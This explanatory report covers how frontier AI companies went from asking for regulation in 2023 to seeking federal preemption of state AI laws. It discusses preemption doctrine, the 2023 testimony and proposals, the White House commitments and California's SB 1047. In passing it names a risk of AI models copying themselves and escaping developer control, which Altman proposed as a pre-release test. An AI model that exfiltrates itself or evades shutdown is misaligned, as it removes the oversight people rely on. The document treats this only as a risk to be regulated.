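# How frontier AI developers moved from welcoming regulation to seeking federal preemption of state AI laws

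## Federal preemption and who regulates AI in the United States

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It has become the main dispute over AI regulation in the United States because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, while several states have passed laws of their own. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, want Congress to override those state laws partly or entirely. In 2023 the heads of several of the same companies asked governments to regulate them, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did so before a Senate subcommittee that May.

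The requests came in 2023, as the US, British and other governments began to address catastrophic risk from advanced AI in policy. Catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of mass deaths, for instance from a weapon that a model helped someone build or from a model that escaped its developer's control. Until then, the subject had mostly occupied researchers and a few philanthropists. In July 2023, the White House announced safety promises from seven AI companies. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November, the British government hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for a summit on the risks.

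The change in the companies' positions between 2023 and the end of 2026 does not by itself show that their earlier requests for oversight were a maneuver, or that the industry produced the alarm of 2023. A company that asked for oversight and later worked to block it may have meant what it said and then changed its mind. It may also have wanted federal rules all along and never state ones. Even if the company was insincere in 2023, someone else may have persuaded governments to act.

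### Who can override a state law

States can regulate companies that do business within their borders without permission from Congress. Congress can legislate too, but on AI it has so far passed only narrow statutes, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act against posting intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Broader bills have stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have each imposed safety duties on the largest developers. Lawmakers estimate that these three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer could hardly avoid their rules by not doing business there.

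Congress gets its power to override state laws from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains the forms of preemption that the Supreme Court recognizes. The simplest is express preemption, in which the text of a federal law specifies which state laws it displaces. For example, a statute might provide that no state may require a safety audit of an AI developer.

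The other forms are implied, meaning a court infers them from the structure and purpose of a federal law. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states may not even add to the federal rules, as with nuclear safety. If Congress created an agency to inspect and approve every frontier model, a developer could argue in court that states could no longer require their own audits.

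Conflict preemption is narrower. It applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. If federal law forbade developers to show unreleased models to outsiders, and a state required outside auditors to examine them, no developer could comply with both. The second kind of conflict would arise if Congress had deliberately let each developer choose its own method of testing and a state prescribed one. Developers could obey both laws, but the state law would defeat the federal purpose.

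Congress can add a savings clause, which protects certain kinds of state law from preemption, though Duke University (2022) cautions that its effect depends on its exact wording. Courts have sometimes started by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

A president has no comparable power, because an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. A state law stands until the task force persuades a judge that it violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State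 AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this objection at every step.

Agencies are a harder case because their regulations can preempt state law when they rest on authority from Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that made a conflict preemption argument: federal regulation would implicitly displace state statutes such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Butler's group answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the theory as a development to watch, and Congress had not yet enacted a statute overriding state AI laws.

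### One audit law under four federal policies

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits. The law, described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough measure of a model's scale. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. From January 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send the report to the state. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

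Under **ceiling preemption**, a federal rule bars states from requiring more than it does. If the federal rule required only a published safety framework, the Illinois audit requirement would end without a replacement. If the rule included its own audit, developers would still be audited every year, but under federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, took the second form. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require an annual audit, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and bar states from imposing audit duties themselves. For a developer that skipped its audit for months, the federal fines could far exceed the Illinois ones. A ceiling can also be temporary, as in an earlier proposal covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

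Under **floor preemption**, the federal rule is a minimum and stricter state laws survive. If a federal law required only a published framework, the Illinois audit requirement would remain, and developers would have to comply with both. If a federal law required a yearly audit, that requirement would extend to the 47 states that have no frontier safety law, and to California and New York, whose laws don't require an audit. State laws that are stricter in one respect and laxer in another are harder to classify. If a state required an audit only every two years but set fines three times as high, someone would have to decide whether its law was "more protective" than a federal law with yearly audits. Broadband Breakfast raised that question about Trahan's own later proposal, in November 2026, to turn the bill into a floor.

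A **moratorium** is a ban for a set period on enforcing state AI laws, whether or not a federal standard replaces them. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed any moratorium on the ability of states "to enforce their own" AI laws. Under a moratorium, the Illinois statute would remain law, but the attorney general could not enforce it. If a ten-year moratorium began in January 2027, nine years of audits, from 2028 through 2036, would become optional. A developer could skip an audit or publish a flattering summary of it without being fined. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

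A **condition on federal funds** would leave the Illinois law valid, so it is not preemption in the strict sense. Developers would still owe their audits and the attorney general could still sue, but the state would lose federal money for as long as it kept the law. Congress got states to raise the drinking age to 21 this way, by withholding highway funds. Executive Order 14365 took a similar approach, making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in the federal broadband program. The effect depends on how much money a state stands to lose, how easily it can do without it, and how much its legislators care about the law.

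A company can want both preemption and rules, even strict ones. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts, who argued for preemption, wrote that Congress could either set standards for frontier models itself or stop the states from doing so without setting any. A Senate draft from September 2026 takes the first approach. It would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop a model's release, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company might also oppose any federal override and still lobby against the Illinois audit requirement. One can therefore learn little from a company's stated support for "a federal standard" without knowing what the standard would require and which state laws it would remove.

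Most companies that want preemption defend it with the patchwork argument that many differing state laws would burden AI developers and slow the United States in its competition with China. Roberts warned of fifty different safety standards and pointed to 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures, though many bills never become law. The three state laws on frontier safety are very similar, and Levi and colleagues report that all three use the same computing and revenue thresholds. They differ on some points that affect compliance, such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. These three laws do impose a real burden, but it is much smaller than that of fifty separate regimes. The patchwork argument is stronger for the many other state bills on hiring software, chatbots and other uses of AI.

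### What a rule can demand

Licensing goes further than requiring an audit because a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. None of the three state laws requires a license. The Senate draft comes closer by giving the government power to block a model, but a developer may still go ahead unless the government intervenes.

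Liability makes a developer pay for harm after its model has caused it. It often rests on a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would place such a duty on AI developers, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Federal preemption can displace state liability claims as well as state regulation. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety scheme displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. An AI company that obtained a federal safety standard might hope for the same protection from lawsuits.

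Voluntary commitments, such as those of July 2023, are published safety promises that no law enforces. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it misled its customers. The Illinois law falls between a voluntary promise and a conventional rule. The state lists the topics that a developer's framework must cover, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks whether it kept to them. A developer could therefore pass an audit by following a weak framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

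### The companies and their allies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off the commercial rush into AI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and presents safety as its purpose. Google develops its Gemini models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for years let anyone download its Llama models, which gave it a particular stake in whether developers are held responsible for what others do with a model. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells AI services to businesses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which is one reason they have directed so much of their lobbying at that state's bills.

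Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, has argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and not the building of models. TechNet, an association of technology executives, lobbies Congress and state legislatures. Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, speaks mainly to Democrats. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, also sues states over their internet laws.

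A trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants, since the group can oppose a bill on behalf of some members while others stay silent or support it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observed that the Illinois audit law faced fierce opposition from a technology lobby that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

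## What AI companies asked governments for in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked governments to license the most advanced AI models, Anthropic asked for mandatory safety tests, and Google wanted existing agencies to regulate AI. IBM and Meta opposed licensing, though all six companies said government had some part to play. At the same time, OpenAI was objecting to the EU's AI Act, the only comprehensive AI law then close to passing.

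### OpenAI's proposal for a licensing agency

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his opening statement, he said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. He was more definite under questioning. According to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license, and Altman said yes. He also agreed that the agency issuing licenses should be able to take one away, even if that put a company out of business.

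Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific rules, and Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and make sure that licensees met safety standards.
2. The standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
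3. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

All three were binding. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today." He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By that standard, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not have needed a license.

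Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where to set the threshold. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, with the threshold changing as algorithms improved. He preferred to base it on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A regulator can check a computing threshold before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only after it is built. Altman's examples are also hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. He had earlier told Senator Josh Hawley that the power of such models to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns, so a persuasion threshold might have covered GPT-4. He was answering on the spot and offered to send Ossoff a more considered answer.

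Altman supported lighter rules for products already on the market. He said people should know when they are talking to an AI and should be able to keep their data out of training. He rejected the six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 that an open letter had called for in March. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own. Elon Musk, who had signed it, publicly announced xAI in July.

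Altman wanted regulators to put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to spare start-ups and open-source projects. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. This concern was a caveat to his request for regulation in 2023, but it was much more central to his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, when he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

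The senators were impressed. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before it to "plead with us to regulate them." Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had heard many industries support regulation in general but oppose every specific rule. He thought these companies' willingness was genuine. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* relayed a report that Altman had also spoken to about 60 lawmakers at a private dinner the night before.

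Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, and thought it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years. They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy a model. As steps toward it, companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then impose them. They also raised the possibility of an agreed annual limit on the growth of AI capabilities.

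The three founders said companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Altman had been a little more favorable to audits in his testimony, calling independent audits of current models very important, though he may have meant voluntary ones. Either way, OpenAI's request for strict regulation concerned models that nobody had yet built, and the company was giving up little by making it, though it would have given up a great deal later if Congress had agreed and the models had arrived on schedule.

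### Microsoft's plan to license models and data centers

On May 25, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call and proposed how licensing might work. In *Governing AI* (2023), its president, Brad Smith, divided the industry into layers. Companies that use AI in their products would mostly answer to existing laws. For instance, the ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending applies whether a bank relies on AI or loan officers to approve mortgages. Smith wanted new law and a new agency for the most capable models and the data centers that run them.

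Under Smith's plan, a developer would notify the agency before a large training run. It would look for dangerous capabilities, have its own staff and outside experts test the model, and pass several checkpoints. It would then need a license to deploy the model, and would have to run it in a licensed data center and keep monitoring it after release. The data center's operator would have to meet separate security requirements. Smith suggested that operators might also report any computing that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. This would have given the agency a way to catch developers who never applied for a license, which Altman had not proposed in his testimony.

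Smith proposed starting with a computing threshold and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order." He wanted to cover only a small number of models but gave GPT-4 as an example, so Microsoft's proposal might have applied to existing models, which Altman's would not have. He also asked for a law requiring "safety brakes," meaning a reliable way to shut a system down, in any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid.

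The plan was mainly national. Smith added that licensing should allow for cooperation between countries, since developers can easily move trained models across borders. Microsoft recommended the same blueprint to European governments in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*.

Microsoft's data centers could qualify for a license more easily than a small competitor's. Smith denied that only the largest cloud companies would be eligible. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, supported creating a regulatory agency but warned of regulatory capture if the rules became so burdensome that only big companies could comply.

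In September Microsoft went further and backed a specific proposal, Blumenthal and Hawley's bipartisan outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers. The outline named GPT-4 as an example of a model the law would cover and said the new body would cooperate with state attorneys general. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the outline's licensing regime as "a sensible balance." This is better evidence of what the company would accept than the May blueprint, because the terms were written by two senators with the power to hold hearings and would have covered a product that Microsoft was already selling.

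### Anthropic's compulsory tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the same subcommittee on July 25. In May, he had joined Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In his testimony, Amodei proposed policies, which the statement had not done, and focused on a nearer-term danger.

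*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps in making one require expertise that a person can't get from textbooks or a search engine. Amodei reported that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably," and that models might fill in all of them in two to three years if progress continued and nobody added safeguards. He only outlined the results and offered senators a private briefing on the details, so the public could not check the forecast.

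Amodei made three recommendations. He wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to finished models, and said companies like his own "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards." He wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He also wanted funding for research into testing, because nobody could yet reliably predict what a model might do before many people used it.

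The tests would have been binding on American companies, including Amodei's own, and would have covered models expected within a few years. Amodei acknowledged that they might "lead to a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. OpenAI's founders had also discussed limiting the growth of capabilities, but as one option for a future international arrangement.

Amodei proposed that no model go on sale until it passes a test, but he did not ask for licensing or a new agency. Such a rule does much of what a license does, except that a license can also stop a developer before training begins. He wanted the overseer to be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST does not regulate companies, so Congress would have had to give it new powers to block a model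 that failed or find another agency to do so, and Amodei did not say which. He was also vague about which models the rule would cover, referring to "new and more powerful models" in one place and to tests "for all models" in another.

Two professors made the case for licensing at that hearing. Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal calling for licenses for people and organizations that work on powerful AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley supported licensing and a national agency, and wanted the government to recall any system that broke the rules.

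### Google and the existing agencies

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked for advice on how to hold AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments by its June deadline. OpenAI and Microsoft favored a new agency that would license developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*, while Google argued that the government already had the agencies it needed.

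Google proposed what it called a hub-and-spoke approach, in which NIST, the hub, would give technical guidance to the regulators of particular industries, the spokes. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes the company as wanting this "rather than" a new department. The Food and Drug Administration might judge an AI system that reads X-rays, for example, and banking regulators might judge one that approves loans, with both drawing on NIST's methods. In a passage reprinted by Newsio (2023), Google argued that AI raises different issues in health care, finance and other regulated industries.

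That approach makes sense for a medical device but works less well for the danger Amodei described. A general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a weapon is not a medical or financial product, so no industry regulator would clearly be responsible for it. Google's plan would have let industry regulators enforce their rules, but it would not have required anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

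Google and Microsoft disagreed less than the argument over a "Department of AI" suggested. Smith had quoted Google's advice on industry regulators with approval and adopted it for AI products. The companies disagreed about the most capable models, for which Microsoft wanted a second set of rules.

### Opponents of licensing

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified alongside Altman. She asked Congress for "precision regulation," meaning binding rules for risky uses of AI but not for the technology itself. For example, a company using AI in hiring would have to assess it for bias and tell applicants about it. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." She was less firm on licenses, saying that some tools might need one. Later in the hearing she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could envision a need for a specialized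 agency. IBM's position had hardened by September, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged lawmakers not to create a licensing regime.

Meta had a more direct reason to object. In July it released Llama 2, its newest downloadable model, which people could adapt and build into products with some restrictions. Smith's plan would have required a licensed developer to monitor its model after release and keep it in a licensed data center. Meta could do neither once people were running Llama on their own machines, so the plan would have come close to banning the open release of models above its threshold. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in October that regulating research and development would be counterproductive, and he called fears that AI would soon threaten humanity premature. Meta did not oppose every government role, and its chief executive, Mark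 Zuckerberg, told senators in September that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. In December Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development.

Some investors never welcomed regulation. In June Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay arguing that AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they could. His firm's later campaign against AI regulation was consistent with that position.

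### OpenAI and the European AI Act

While Altman was asking Congress for rules, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, a law that places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. On May 24, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman criticized the current draft to reporters in London. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He took this back within two days and said the company had no plans to leave.

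In June 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. The magazine had obtained a paper from the European Commission that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI objected to an amendment that could have made systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E high-risk by default. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told *TIME* that it had commented at the request of European policymakers. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to place the heavier duties on companies that put a general-purpose model to a risky use, rather than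 on the model's developer.

The OpenAI lobbying paper that *TIME* reported on argued that existing models did not deserve the strictest treatment. Altman made the same argument openly to Hirono, and OpenAI's founders repeated it in their post. The paper also came eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before ChatGPT, so *TIME*'s report does not show OpenAI saying one thing in Washington and the opposite in Brussels. Altman's remark about leaving Europe is harder to excuse, because he made it in the same month as his testimony. Together, the European episode and the American requests suggest that OpenAI was willing to accept strict rules for future models but resisted them for the models it was selling.

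### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the technology's social risks, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

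The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market, so the companies could keep selling their current products without new testing. The promise to protect models applied to unreleased ones, so Meta could sign it in the same week that it released Llama 2 for free.

The companies' commitments included no penalties for breaking them and no inspector to check compliance. A company that promised outside testing could choose the testers, decide how much to publish, and still release a model that did badly. At the July hearing, Blumenthal commended President Biden for securing the commitments, then called them "unspecific and unenforceable." Amodei, whose company had signed them, said in written testimony for the same hearing that Congress could go further by making the tests compulsory and requiring models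 to pass them.

The companies did act on some of the promises, although OpenAI's evidence is self-reported. It published an account of its progress in October, before the Bletchley Park summit. In AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, the summary of *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* mentions work on a "Preparedness Framework," the company's system for managing severe risks.

The signatories said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests, so the commitments were a stopgap for it. But Meta could sign the same document and still hope that Congress would never pass a licensing law, so a signature is poor evidence of what a company wanted from legislation.

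### What the companies said about state laws

State AI laws hardly came up. Altman did not discuss them in his oral testimony, and neither Amodei's written testimony nor the post by OpenAI's founders mentions them. Smith's licensing plan gave the states no role. At the May hearing, Marcus, who spoke for no AI company, raised the problem that later became the patchwork argument. He worried that Missouri and California might adopt different rules, which would force developers to train a separate, expensive model for each. Altman spoke next and said he echoed Marcus, but then discussed only international standards. Senator Marsha Blackburn brought up federal preemption at the same hearing, in connection with online privacy.

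This silence has more than one possible explanation. The companies may never have wanted state regulation, which would fit their requests for federal or international rules. But no state had yet passed a safety law for frontier models, so the companies had little reason to ask Congress to override such laws. The 2023 requests are therefore a firm baseline for judging whether a company later abandoned licensing or compulsory testing, but weak evidence of whether it changed its mind about state regulation.

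| Company | Request or position in 2023 | Binding or voluntary | Models covered | Federal or international | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing agency, safety standards, independent audits | Binding, with voluntary first steps toward an international body | Future models above a capability or computing threshold | Federal first, then international | Not discussed |
| Microsoft | New agency to license models and data centers | Binding | A small class of "highly capable" models, possibly including GPT-4 | Federal, with international cooperation | No role in its licensing plan; the Senate outline it backed involved state attorneys general |
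| Anthropic | Safety tests that models must pass before release; cybersecurity standards | Binding | New and more powerful models, with no set threshold | Federal, through NIST | Not discussed |
| Google | Existing industry regulators, guided by NIST | Binding where those regulators have authority | AI in regulated industries | Federal | Not part of its hub-and-spoke proposal |
| IBM | Rules for risky uses; against licensing by September | Binding for risky uses | None as such; rules would follow the use | Federal | Not discussed at the May hearing |
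| Meta | Against licensing; signed the White House commitments | Voluntary | Under the commitments, models beyond those on the market | Federal | Not covered by the commitments |
| xAI (Elon Musk) | Musk signed the call for a six-month pause before publicly announcing the company | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as the fallback | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Addressed to all laboratories and governments | Not covered by the letter |

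## 2024: the companies and California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first American bill to impose on frontier developers duties like those discussed in 2023. It would have made them test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers and hire outside auditors. It did not include the licensing requirement that Altman and Smith had proposed, but OpenAI still opposed it, as did Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic withheld its support at first and later judged that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

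### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who did extensive further training (fine-tuning) on a covered model could also become responsible for the result. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing threshold. The bill therefore applied to the next generation of models, roughly where Altman had wanted licensing to begin.

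Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered copies the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions.

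Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as a biological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered comparable damage by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would have been a crime when committed by a person. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The developer made that judgment itself, without needing an official's approval, but might have to defend it later.

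After release, the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Every year, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance and, from January 2026, an independent auditor had to check the company's compliance. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. That rule resembled Smith's suggestion in 2023 that data centers report large training runs.

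The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, so a company that fell behind its competitors on safety would have been easier to sue.

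### What the August amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15, two weeks before the final votes. The following description of the changes draws on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and on the text of the bill before and after the amendments. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

| Subject | Before the amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care," the usual standard in injury law |
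| Main penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, supervised by a nine-member board |
| False statements about safety | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion of a model named as remedies | Injunctions, without naming those two |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions and sent to the attorney general |
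| Fine-tuning | A computing threshold that officials could change | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on it |
| Prices for models and computing | Uniform price schedules | No such requirement |

Most of these changes favored the companies, but the final text also added a duty to publish and required auditors to follow binding state regulations. The change to penalties mattered most, because a developer that skipped its safety tests without any ill effect could have faced a court order but not the fine based on training costs.

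### Anthropic's two letters

Many of the amendments followed a list that Anthropic (2024) had sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23. The company took a "support if amended" position, meaning that it opposed the bill as written and promised to support it only if legislators made all of its changes.

Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before any harm. Each developer would publish a safety protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Officials could still act in advance if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the company would share liability even when someone else had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack planned on the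 laptop, but argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

A year earlier, Amodei had asked Congress to require every new model to pass tests before sale. Anthropic was now asking California for much less. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so a state agency might mandate the wrong ones. The company's own leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. But deterrence works poorly against the harms in question, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

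The legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the pricing rules, all of which Anthropic had opposed. It kept the rules for cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. (SB 53, the narrower California law that followed in 2025, adopted the longer deadline.)

In an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He considered the cost of compliance manageable. He cited as a main benefit the requirement that companies adopt a protocol and be honest about it, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public about their testing. He still worried about how the state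 would write the auditing rules and about injunctions issued before any harm. His assessment was favorable but not a full endorsement, since he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

### OpenAI's federal-only argument

OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day, six days after the amendments. OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but argued that regulation of frontier models must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level." Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave two main reasons.

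Kwon's stronger argument concerned national security. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the people who understand those weapons mostly work for federal agencies. Few of them also understand AI, and Kwon argued that states competing for those few would spread the expertise too thinly. A state lawyer judging whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen might also need classified information.

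Kwon's other reason was that one national set of rules would serve American companies better than "a patchwork of state laws" and help the United States shape global standards. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said were regulated mainly by the federal government. The comparison is imperfect because states have regulated local telephone service for more than a century. He also accepted that states could make rules on hiring bias and deepfakes, so OpenAI was not yet objecting to state AI laws in general.

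But no federal law imposing similar duties was close to passing. Kwon wrote that Congress was considering "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, another would expand researchers' access to computing, and the third would fund AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model before release, and none became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

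Kwon also pointed to the voluntary White House commitments and to Biden's executive order. The order contained binding reporting rules, but a new president could revoke it at will. Wiener noted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that the Republican Party had promised to do so in its July platform. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Amodei's letter reached a different conclusion about the same problem. He agreed that national security matters "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. California could meanwhile draw on federal expertise by relying on the AI Safety Institute's guidance. The bill already required developers to consider that guidance and the state's auditing rules to be consistent with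 it.

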